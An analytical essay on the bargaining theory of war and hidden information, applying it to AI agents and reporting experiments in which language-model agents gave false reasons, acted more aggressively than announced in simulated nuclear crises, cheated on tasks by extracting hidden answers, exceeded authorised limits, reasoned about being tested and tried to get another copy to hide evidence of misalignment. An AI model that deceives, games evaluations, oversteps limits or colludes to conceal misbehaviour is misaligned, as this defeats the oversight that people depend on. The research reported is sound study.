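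These differences are in the direction the theory predicts. But the high-demand buyers imitated low-demand buyers least when they were impatient, which is when the theory gives them the most reason to do it. The models seem to have learned the general strategy of posing as a low-demand buyer, but not when it is most useful.

Agents also mislead when nobody has told them to maximise anything. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated an office in which AI agents assigned tasks on behalf of four employees. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a certain colleague, and other agents pressed them for reasons. Among agents running on openly available models, 135 pursued this preference, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. All of them could have declined to explain, and some did. Their instructions forbade them even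 to hint at private matters, so the experiment shows how a duty of confidentiality can lead to deception.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compared models' announcements with their actions in a setting with much higher imagined stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models declared an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

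The models' actions matched their declarations about 70 per cent of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its declarations 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and at high levels 60 per cent. At these middle and high levels it almost never threatened more than it carried out, so its misrepresentation was closer to feigning weakness than to bluffing.

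Honesty could be a disadvantage. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of these games against other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's earlier threats had not matched its actions, and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which a rule simulating accidents then turned into all-out war.

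Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of preventing it, but the evidence is thin. In the one game Claude played against itself, nuclear use came on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 was just as credible in its one game against itself, which lasted the full 40 turns.

These games support few conclusions about real conflict. The models had to declare one action and choose another separately, which encouraged them to consider making the two differ. Their instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have been acting. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. If neither side will concede anything, knowing the truth about each other will not help them find a deal, so the games provide little evidence about whether better information would have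 prevented escalation.

The results may also be fragile. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes evidence that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. It also cites earlier work in which researchers changed a model's decisions in a crisis by rewording the prompt or running it again. Taraz and colleagues found that their agents often remarked that they might be in a test, and a model that treats a crisis as a game has nothing to lose by lying or starting a war.

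Together, these experiments show that language models can mislead a counterpart without being told to, and that training for profit can make this worse. They can't show how often a more capable system would lie when it had something real to lose. A low rate of lying in such tests would also not be enough to reassure a rival. Even if an AI system never lied, its rival would have to know that it was dealing with that system and not one trained to win.

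## Uncertainty about strength and uncertainty about willingness to fight

In the example so far, B has hidden its strength. If B hides its cost of fighting instead, A faces the same kind of gamble, but the problem is easier to solve.

### Whose payoff the secret affects

A expects p − a from a fight, and can calculate this without knowing B's cost, b. Economists call this a case of private values, because each side's secret affects only its own payoff. If B hides its strength, A doesn't know p, so it doesn't know what it would get from a fight. The values are then interdependent, and A may learn about its own prospects from anything B does.

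Fey and Ramsay give a historical case of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about Germany's armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

Some private information is harder to classify as being about strength or willingness to fight. A hidden weapon that would damage A without changing who wins still makes the values interdependent, because it raises A's cost of fighting. A determined B might also fight longer and wear A down, which would change the odds. The simple model leaves out this effect because it treats resolve as willingness to bear costs at given odds.

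### The example with hidden resolve

Suppose A has an even chance of winning and fighting costs it 0.1, so a fight is worth 0.4 to it. Fighting costs B 0.05 if it is determined and 0.35 if it is irresolute, so a determined B needs a share of 0.45 and an irresolute B will accept 0.15.

If A offers 0.45, both types accept and A keeps 0.55. If A offers 0.15, an irresolute B accepts and A keeps 0.85, but a determined B fights and A gets 0.4. Let q now be the chance that B is determined. On average the tough offer gives A

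0.85(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.85 − 0.45q,

which is more than 0.55 whenever q is below two thirds. The table compares this with the original example, where q was the chance that B is strong.

| | B hides its strength | B hides its resolve |
|---|---|---|
| B's minimum share | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.15 or 0.45 |
| What a fight is worth to A | 0.6 or 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A risks a fight if q is below | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| A's chance of winning the fights that happen | 0.4 | 0.5 |
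| Some procedure can guarantee peace | if q is at least one third | always |

The thresholds differ only because, when B is determined, the two sides lose a total of 0.15 from fighting instead of 0.2. The two versions differ more after B refuses a low offer. In the strength version with q = 0.4, A values a fight at 0.48 before the refusal and at 0.3 after it, because A then knows that B is strong. In the resolve version, A values a fight at 0.4 both before and after the refusal.

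B therefore has more to gain from convincing A that it is strong. To avoid a fight, A would concede up to 0.4 of the prize to a B it thinks is weak and up to 0.7 to a B it thinks is strong. If only B's cost of fighting is hidden, A would concede up to 0.6 whatever it believes about that cost. A B that makes the final demand can then ask for 0.6 whether its cost is low or high, so hiding the cost does not cause a fight.

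### When a procedure can guarantee peace

Fey and Ramsay consider every bargaining procedure that ends either in war or in a settlement that divides the whole prize. They require agreements to be voluntary, meaning that each side always has a move that leads either to war or to a settlement it likes at least as much as war, given what the offer has revealed about its opponent. They also assume that a side's type tells it nothing about the other's. A procedure guarantees peace if it has an equilibrium in which no pair of types fights.

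If everyone knows the odds and only the costs of fighting are hidden, an arbitrator can always guarantee peace by proposing to give each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Fighting would give each side that same share minus its costs, so neither has a reason to refuse, however low its costs are.

Such a procedure has to give every type of a party the same expected settlement, as in the running example, so more determined parties can do better than less determined ones only if there is some risk of war. The simplest way to give all types the same settlement is pooling, in which they all behave alike. If costs can be as low as zero, each party's expected settlement must also equal its chance of winning. Leventoğlu and Tarar had guessed that their own model, with hidden costs on both sides, would have a peaceful equilibrium in which the split matches each side's chance of winning,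 perhaps after some delay. Fey and Ramsay show that any such settlement would have to be immediate.

Parties may not choose a peaceful procedure even when one exists. In the resolve example, an arbitrator could give each side half. But at q = 0.4, A expects 0.67 from the tough offer, so it would reject arbitration if it could make a final offer instead.

Now suppose that everyone knows the costs and only strength is hidden. Let P be the chance of winning that the strongest type of A expects against a B of unknown type, and let R be the chance that the strongest type of B expects against an unknown A. Some procedure can guarantee peace if, and only if,

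a + b ≥ P + R − 1.

The strongest A needs a settlement worth at least P − a, and the strongest B needs one worth at least R − b. Every type must again get the same terms, so the condition is that these two amounts add up to at most 1, the value of the prize.

For example, suppose A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak. Equals have an even chance against each other, and a strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. If both are strong, each expects to win 65 per cent of the time. Neither has made a mistake, since each has allowed for the chance that the other is weak. But if the prize is worth 1 and fighting leaves each side worse off by 0.1, each needs at least 0.55 to accept peace. Those shares add up to more than 1, so no procedure can guarantee peace. A guarantee would be possible only if the combined loss from fighting were at least 0.3.

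An outsider could make up the difference of 0.1 by adding to the prize. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might pay this subsidy. But when fighting costs little, the subsidy needed can be almost as large as the prize itself.

The condition also helps to distinguish cases where a better procedure would prevent fighting from cases where no procedure could. In the earlier version of the example with many types, A's chance of winning was equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, and A's best offer led to a fight one third of the time. A expects to win 55 per cent of the time and the strongest B expects to win 60 per cent, so guaranteeing peace requires a total cost of at least 0.15, and the actual cost was 0.2. A and every type of B would have accepted a fixed share for B of between 0.5 and 0.55, and the fights happened only because A could make a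 final offer. If the total cost were below 0.15, changing the procedure could not remove the risk of a fight.

These results address whether the risk of war can be zero, but not how large it is. Fey and Ramsay also leave open what happens when a party hides both its strength and its costs, a case that is probably common.

### How well anyone knows an AI system's strength

The strength of an AI system is hard to measure, even for its owner. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts,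 and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Even the 11.3-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

METR normally counts cheating as failure because it wants to know whether a model can do the task as set. A rival might prefer to count it as success, because in a conflict between computer systems, the ability to find and exploit an unintended flaw could matter more than the ability to write good software.

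Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in a standard harness, where it can carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 per cent in a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At a low reasoning-effort setting, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent respectively.

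OpenAI had already misjudged one of its own models in this way. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8 per cent, then found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the record. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

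None of this is private information if the owner and its rival are equally uncertain. If they reach the same estimate from the same poor evidence, the bargaining range doesn't shrink. An owner's ignorance can even prevent a fight. Suppose that at q = 0.4, B has only a rough test of whether it is strong. Half the time the result is encouraging, which means B is strong with probability 0.6. Otherwise it is discouraging, and the probability is 0.2. A would beat an encouraged B 52 per cent of the time and a discouraged B 64 per cent of the time.

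An encouraged B now needs a share of 0.38, and a discouraged B needs 0.26. A keeps 0.62 if it offers 0.38, which B accepts in either case, and an average of 0.58 if it offers only 0.26. A therefore offers 0.38 and there is no fight, whereas the chance of a fight was 0.4 when B knew its own strength. This result assumes that A knows how unreliable B's test is.

Owners know some things that outsiders don't. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and METR explained that its own was higher because it included unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying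 it could help other developers.

In this case, access to secret results changed the estimate by much less than METR's remaining uncertainty. The estimate covers only one company and concerns the speed of improvement, which is not the same as strength in a conflict. Still, the small change suggests that the owners themselves share much of the uncertainty about AI capability.

### Where an AI agent's resolve comes from

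An AI agent's willingness to fight could come from its training, its instructions, or the wishes of its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), and these can differ. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that two models from the same developer can differ greatly in how reliably they respect a limit. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats, so the same model may behave differently under different instructions.

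A rival that knows only the principal's wishes could therefore make an offer that the agent refuses. In the resolve example, suppose B's principal has a cost of 0.35, but its agent has learned to bargain as if the cost were 0.05. A offers 0.2, which the principal would accept, but the agent refuses. Fighting is worth 0.15 to the principal, instead of the 0.2 it was offered, and 0.4 to A, instead of the 0.8 it would have kept. The principal may not have hidden anything, because it may not have known what its agent would do.

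The principal could test the agent beforehand, but the agent might behave differently in a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, and says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A restrained model and one that only pretends to be restrained would look the same in such tests, unless researchers could tell them apart by examining their internal workings.

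An agent that ignores its limits may also do more damage than its principal intended. A's own payoff from a fight then depends on the agent's disposition, so Fey and Ramsay's more hopeful result for hidden costs no longer applies.

### Are humans and AIs especially likely to disagree?

Goldstein argues that humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. His argument is about AGIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, so tests of current models provide only indirect evidence about it.

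Most of his reasons explain why such a war would be hard to predict. It would have no precedent, and the two sides might fight over information and networks instead of territory. Biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on an opponent made of silicon. AI systems can use surprising strategies in conditions that developers didn't test, and nobody knows how much their speed would help them. A score on a multiple-choice test also can't be converted into a chance of victory.

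Goldstein accepts that these difficulties might affect both sides in the same way, so that they agree about the odds. He therefore adds three reasons to expect disagreement: humans and AIs may reason differently, humans may be overconfident, and bluffs may be more effective when AI capabilities are so uncertain.

Different ways of reasoning could lead to different estimates, but this prevents a deal only if the two sides are too optimistic. Suppose A thinks it would win 40 per cent of the time, while B puts its own chance of winning at only 30 per cent. B therefore gives A a 70 per cent chance, far above A's own estimate, yet the range of deals that both prefer to fighting is wider than if they agreed. Goldstein needs a reason to expect the two sides to err towards optimism.

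Human overconfidence could rule out a peaceful deal. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and to be certain that humans would win a conflict. If humans were that confident and the total cost of fighting were 0.2, no deal would be acceptable to both sides if the AI put its own chance of winning above 20 per cent.

People can also overestimate AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that popular forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) agrees that measurement is getting harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs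 useful. A leader who relied on scores from easily checked tasks might overrate an AI opponent and concede too much. It is hard to say whether decision-makers would overestimate AI more often than they underestimate it.

Goldstein's point about bluffing depends on the AI knowing something about its strength that humans don't. If humans knew that an AI was as ignorant of its chances as they were, they would have no reason to take its boasts seriously. Bluffing is a more serious problem if AI systems can test themselves in secret or deliberately do badly on tests that humans give them. Goldstein gives good reasons to expect large errors about the odds, but makes a weaker case that the two sides' errors would rule out a deal.

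### Copies and shared training

Goldstein suggests designing AIs to analyse information as humans do, so that both sides would estimate the odds similarly. By the same reasoning, two copies of one model should agree more often than two unrelated systems, because they would probably interpret the same evidence alike. A copy could also learn something about its opponent's trained dispositions by examining its own behaviour, if it knew the opponent was a copy.

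But shared training doesn't give both copies the same evidence. The two copies of GPT-5.1 in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment often failed to agree because each had a figure that the other lacked. Copies may also have different instructions and principals, so a copy cannot infer its opponent's resolve from its own. It also cannot assume that they are equally strong. ARC Prize's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from the same model in different harnesses, and opponents in a real conflict could also differ in computing power, tools and access to networks.

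Copies could also share a bias. If both overrate the model they are built on, the errors may cancel out, because each overrates its opponent as much as itself. But if training has made the model overconfident about whichever side it is on, each copy might give itself a 65 per cent chance of winning an even fight. If fighting had a total cost of 0.2, they would then find no deal that both preferred to fighting.

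Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of architectures and very different ways of thinking, to make it harder for them to act together against humans. But if he is right that similar reasoning brings estimates closer together, this variety would also make AIs more likely to disagree about their odds of winning conflicts with each other.

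## Is private information a cause of war in its own right?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. Critics have asked whether rational parties could both be optimistic, whether a war that started this way would last, and whether anyone could test the explanation.

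### Can two rational parties both expect to win?

Suppose two parties share a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probability to everything if neither had private information. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that such parties cannot "agree to disagree". Their probability estimates must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each party knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on.

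The earlier example of two strong sides shows why. Each expected to win 65 per cent of the time, while a weak side would have expected to win 35 per cent. If each learned that the other's estimate was 65 per cent, it would know it faced a strong opponent and would lower its own estimate to 50 per cent.

A party's willingness to fight reveals something about its private information, so the parties may not even need to compare estimates. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a fee of less than 1/6, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If they tie, they pay only the fee. If either declines to play, neither gains or loses anything.

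Judging by her own die alone, Alice would play with a 4 or more. With a 4, she would win three times in six and lose twice, for an average gain of 1/6, which is more than the fee. But Bob can reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 for the same reason. A 5 can then only tie or lose, so both should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only a 6, which can only tie, and a tie isn't worth the fee, so they never play.

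Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. They assume that the parties share a prior, that everyone knows when war is about to begin, and that war begins only if both parties choose it over a peaceful settlement. The settlement's terms may depend on the parties' private information, but not on which of them chose to settle.

Suppose war still happened in some situations. Averaged over those situations, A's chance of winning would have to be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting, a. B's chance would have to be at least its own share plus b. The two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so adding the conditions gives

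1 ≥ 1 + a + b,

which is impossible if fighting costs anything.

Leaders in this model still never fight, even if they ignore bad news or fail to notice what silence implies. War becomes possible if they rule out the true situation altogether or start from sufficiently different priors.

### When either side can start the war

Slantchev and Tarar argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that Fey and Ramsay get peace only by assuming that war requires both sides' consent, although a country can attack without its victim's agreement. Suppose a fight is worth 1/4 to each side after costs, and the settlement gives A 4/5 and B 1/5. B would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's game A can impose the settlement on it. The game resembles trade in a risky asset, where anyone who doubts the deal can refuse it.

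Changing one rule of the dice game shows how important this is. Suppose either player can force the other to play. Alice's decision now matters only when Bob has not forced the game, which suggests that he rolled a low number. If Bob would force it with a 4 or more, her decision matters only when he has a 1, 2 or 3, so she should force it with a 3. But if Bob would also force it with a 3, her decision matters only when he has a 1 or 2, so she should force it with a 2 as well. In the resulting equilibrium, every player with a 2 or more forces the game, so they play unless both roll a 1, which is 35 times out of 36.

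Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, find the same reversal when either country can start a war. In one of their examples, no type of either country expects to gain by fighting if it considers only its own strength. The example has a peaceful equilibrium, but it also has one in which eight of the nine possible pairings end in war. Each type that attacks does so because an opponent that would not attack must be weak. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism does not explain such wars, since they can happen when only one side or neither is optimistic.

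In another of their examples, each country is equally likely to have a new weapon, only a defence against it, or neither. The table shows A's chance of winning.

| | B has the weapon | B has only the defence | B has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A has only the defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Peace gives each country half of the prize, and fighting reduces each country's payoff by less than 1/15. In equilibrium, only countries with the weapon attack, so war follows in five of the nine pairings. A country with only the defence keeps the peace, even though its 57 per cent chance of winning against an unknown opponent seems to favour attacking. Its decision matters only if its opponent would not attack, which means that the opponent has no weapon and the odds are even.

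If A learned what B had, and B knew this, war would become more common. Suppose B has only the defence. An informed A would never attack it, because A's chance of winning would be at most 50 per cent. B can therefore no longer infer anything about A from A's restraint, so it goes back to expecting to win 57 per cent of the time, and attacks. War now follows in seven of the nine pairings. This supports Clifton's warning that a partial improvement in disclosure could make conflict worse even if perfect disclosure would prevent it. However, the example fixes the peace terms at half each, and an informed A might avoid some of these wars by offering B more.

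### What the dispute settles

Slantchev and Tarar also defend mutual optimism in the basic bargaining model, where A makes a final offer to a weak or strong B. They call A optimistic if it thinks B is likely enough to be weak to justify the tough offer, and B optimistic if it is strong. With these definitions, war happens exactly when both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay object that A has no private information in this model, and that A is optimistic about whether B will accept its offer rather than about winning a war. They add that A's optimism disappears before the fighting starts. When B refuses, A learns that B is strong, and A would then rather offer B 0.5 than fight. If the two had a "hot line", A would call with that offer. In their view, war happens because A has no chance to make that call in the model.

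With more than two types, A may stay optimistic after a refusal. Suppose B is one of three types, which would win 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time and have probabilities of 37, 33 and 30 per cent, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A's best offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A thinks there is a 48 per cent chance that B is the strongest type. If A could then make a second and final offer, it would offer 0.4, which the strongest type would refuse.

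Slantchev and Tarar also reply that B's threat to fight is empty if A can always use the hot line to reopen talks before B attacks. B cannot fight without A's permission in this model, so A can keep the status quo forever by making unacceptable offers, even if B would do better by fighting. Without any risk of war, A also cannot learn anything about B's strength from B's refusals.

I find this reply convincing as a criticism of the hot line, because a dissatisfied party in a real crisis can usually attack. -->

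Fey and Ramsay have the stronger argument about the term "mutual optimism". Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, try several definitions and find none under which mutual optimism is both necessary and sufficient for war. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, add that when peace terms are fixed and either side can start a war, the possibility that one side is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war.

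Private information can still cause war in other ways, as Fey and Ramsay say in their 2007 article. Their argument there rules out only the case in which two rational parties with a common prior both choose war over an available settlement because each expects to do better by fighting. The limit they found on bargaining procedures, which applies when strength is hidden and fighting would do the parties little harm, holds even if the parties share a prior.

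### Why would such a war last?

Fighting reveals information, because a weak army loses battles and a government with little resolve looks for a way to end the war. If uncertainty were the only obstacle to a deal, the parties should settle once they have learned enough about each other. Yet by Fearon's count, a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more.

Powell argues that informational explanations often account poorly for long conflicts and give an odd reading of some historical cases. A government may fight because it has become certain that no concession will satisfy its rival, even though certainty should bring peace if uncertainty is what causes war. Powell thinks commitment problems can help explain such cases, either alongside an informational problem or as the main cause. A party that expects its rival to grow stronger and demand more may keep fighting even when it knows everything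 about the rival's present strength.

The same war can often be explained by either private information or a commitment problem. Fey and Ramsay ask whether German leaders in 1914 were optimistic about beating France and Russia or feared that waiting would make things worse. General Moltke wrote of fighting a preventive war while Germany could still come out of it fairly well, which fits a commitment problem better.

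Defenders of the informational explanation can reply that learning may be slow, as it is in Baliga and Sjöström's model of long wars. This reply works when a side's strength is hidden. Powell has the better case when only the costs of fighting are hidden, because Fearon found that such wars end almost at once when offers come quickly.

The two causes can also work together. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines hidden information with shifting power and finds that learning through fighting can prolong a war instead of ending it.

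An example shows how learning could have this effect. Suppose winning is worth 1 to A, which would win 70 per cent of the time today and lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, so fighting now is worth 0.6. If B's strength stays the same, a settlement gives A 0.7. If B is secretly about to grow stronger, A's chance of winning will fall to 30 per cent, and B will later renegotiate and leave A with at most 0.4. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is growing, it expects up to 0.64 from settling and keeps the peace. If it learns that B is growing, it fights, because B cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to renegotiate.

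### Delay instead of war

Private information might only delay an agreement, as in the peaceful equilibria that Leventoğlu and Tarar found for patient parties. If parties can always keep talking, uncertainty need not lead to war.

Fey and Ramsay cite this result as evidence that the risk-return tradeoff depends heavily on somewhat arbitrary assumptions about who makes offers and when. Slantchev and Tarar, one of whom co-wrote the original paper, read it more cautiously. They argue that the risky outcome is the only equilibrium when one side has all the bargaining power, and that sharing that power allows other equilibria without making the risky one unreasonable.

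Leventoğlu and Tarar's result is also limited because the parties in their model hide only their costs of fighting. When parties hide their strength and the costs of fighting are low, Fey and Ramsay's limit applies even to procedures with unlimited counteroffers, so patience alone cannot remove the risk of war.

### Can anyone predict which disputes end in war?

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the informational explanation implies scholars will struggle to explain why particular disputes become wars. If scholars can observe that one state is stronger than another, the states can observe it too and will already have adjusted their demands. A dispute must then become a war because of something the rivals could not see, and scholars usually cannot see it either. Its effect therefore falls into a statistical model's error term, the part of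 the outcome that the model leaves unexplained.

In the running example at q = 0.4, an observer who knows everything A knows can predict that 40 per cent of such disputes will end in a fight, but not which ones. Private information can still be the cause of the fights even though the observer cannot predict each one. The observer can test whether fights become more common when they destroy or use up less, or when the possible types differ more, and statistical studies of states can look for similar patterns.

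Researchers who study AI agents can know both sides' private information. Erdogan and colleagues set the private cost and value in each of their negotiations, so they could reveal the figures and count how many fewer negotiations failed. Historians can learn what each side kept private only when archives open, and they can't rerun the crisis with that information revealed.

### Would sufficiently rational AI systems ever fight?

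In online discussions of AI, some people argue that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. War wastes resources, and on this view it happens only because the parties disagree about who would win. Rational agents would agree on the odds and divide the resources accordingly instead of fighting.

This argument depends on more than rationality, because Aumann's theorem also assumes that the agents have a common prior and that their estimates are common knowledge. In the running example, A and B could reason perfectly from the same prior, and A would still not know whether B was strong. The agents would reach the same estimate only if B could prove its strength and chose to do so.

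Agreement on the odds would not be enough to prevent a fight either. In the example with hidden resolve, both sides know each has an even chance of winning, but A still risks a fight because it expects to gain more from the tough offer than from an even split.

The common prior is a separate assumption that rational agents might not satisfy. Jonathan Kirshner, another political scientist, doubts that experts with the same evidence would always reach the same conclusion about something as complicated as a war. Naam and the AI forecasters he criticises draw very different conclusions from the same charts, which gives Kirshner's doubt some support. Two AI systems with different training could likewise start from different assumptions.

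Suppose A has a new method of attacking computer networks, and both sides know exactly how A built it. If the method works, A would win a conflict 90 per cent of the time, and if it fails, 30 per cent. A thinks the method has an 80 per cent chance of working, and B thinks 20 per cent. A therefore puts its own chance of winning at 78 per cent, while B puts its own at 58 per cent. If their combined losses from fighting would equal 20 per cent of the value of what they are dividing, no fixed division exists that both prefer to fighting, and disclosure cannot help because neither is hiding anything.

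New evidence could narrow the disagreement between A and B. Suppose they run trials that are twice as likely to succeed if the method works as if it doesn't. After three successes, A puts its chance of winning at 88 per cent and B puts its own at 30 per cent. Their combined overconfidence has fallen from 0.36 to 0.18, which is less than the cost of fighting, so a deal is now possible.

They could also agree in advance that A will get 0.9 of the prize if a conclusive test shows that the method works, and 0.3 if it does not. A expects 0.78 from this agreement and B expects 0.58, so each prefers it to a fight. Some participants in the online discussions similarly propose that the agents simulate a war, or fight a very small one, and accept the result. If both sides agreed on the odds after the test, neither would gain by fighting. But a convincing test might be hard to design without fighting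 a real war. It could also show B how to defend against A's method, so A might prefer to leave the disagreement unresolved.

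## What the record of states shows about openness and war

If private information is a common cause of war, states that know more about their rivals should fight less often. Historians can examine what each side in a particular war did not know and whether anyone could have told them. Political scientists can compare many states to see whether those with better information fight less, although it is hard to tell whether the information is the reason.

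### Hidden strength in 1904

Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War as his example of hidden strength. Both countries wanted influence in Korea and Manchuria, and they exchanged proposals during 1903, but Russia made no real concessions. Its leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. On 4 February 1904, at the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. If Russia put its own chances at 90 per cent, both sides would have preferred a division to war only if their combined expected losses from fighting were worth more than 40 per cent of what they were disputing.

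Japan had better information than Russia. Its intelligence service knew Russia's forces in the region well, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own untested army. They had no good way to share this knowledge with Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared.

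According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. It is less clear why Russia underrated Japan. The historian Ian Nish writes that many Russians held a "derisory" view of the Japanese army, and suggests that the army's deliberate secrecy may have contributed to it. But if the Russians were simply prejudiced, they might have dismissed good evidence too. The war can also be read as preventive. The Japanese chief of staff's estimate applied only to an immediate attack, and the Trans-Siberian Railway would soon let Russia move troops east more quickly. Even if Japan had proved its strength in 1904, it would still have feared being weaker later.

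### Hidden resolve in 1914

In July 1914, Germany secretly backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join the war, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that Britain and France were backing Russia only because they thought Germany was bluffing.

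Bethmann Hollweg also hid how strongly Germany supported Austria. Revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor, which could have lost him the support of Germany's Social Democrats and turned British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

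Historians disagree about whether German leaders misjudged their opponents or wanted the war. Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that the leaders wanted it, in which case an earlier British warning might have changed little. A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, which fits General Moltke's remarks about fighting before Germany's position got worse. Debs (2020) points out another difficulty in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. If each side had been reasoning carefully, the other's enthusiasm should have made it less confident.

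The two cases would have required different kinds of openness. Japan could in principle have shown Russia its army and its plans, though it would have lost some military advantage by doing so. In 1914 Germany heard the truth about Russia's resolve and did not believe it, and inspecting Russian barracks could not have shown whether Britain would fight.

### Satellites and surprise attacks

The most direct statistical evidence on openness comes from a study of spy satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 for military disputes with high casualties. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either state had reconnaissance satellites, and especially if both did.

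In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke explain why satellites might have this effect even though states buy them to gain an advantage. Most spying works only if the target doesn't know about it. A state that secretly learns of a gap in its rival's defences is tempted to attack, because the rival will close the gap if the state mentions it in negotiations. But satellites work even when everyone knows about them. A state preparing a large attack knows its rival is watching, so it can't count on surprise. The rival can then worry less about a surprise attack, so it has less reason to strike first.

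This explanation is partly about a commitment problem. Suppose two evenly matched states would each lose 0.1 by fighting over a prize worth 1, but whichever attacks by surprise wins 65 per cent of the time. Each expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. If satellites reduce the attacker's chance of winning to 55 per cent, each expects only 0.45 from attacking, so any division that gives both at least 0.45 can last. The satellites help because neither state could credibly promise not to attack first, even though each knows the other's strength and resolve. Early and Gartzke's result is therefore better evidence that visible preparations discourage attacks than that hidden strength or resolve had been causing them.

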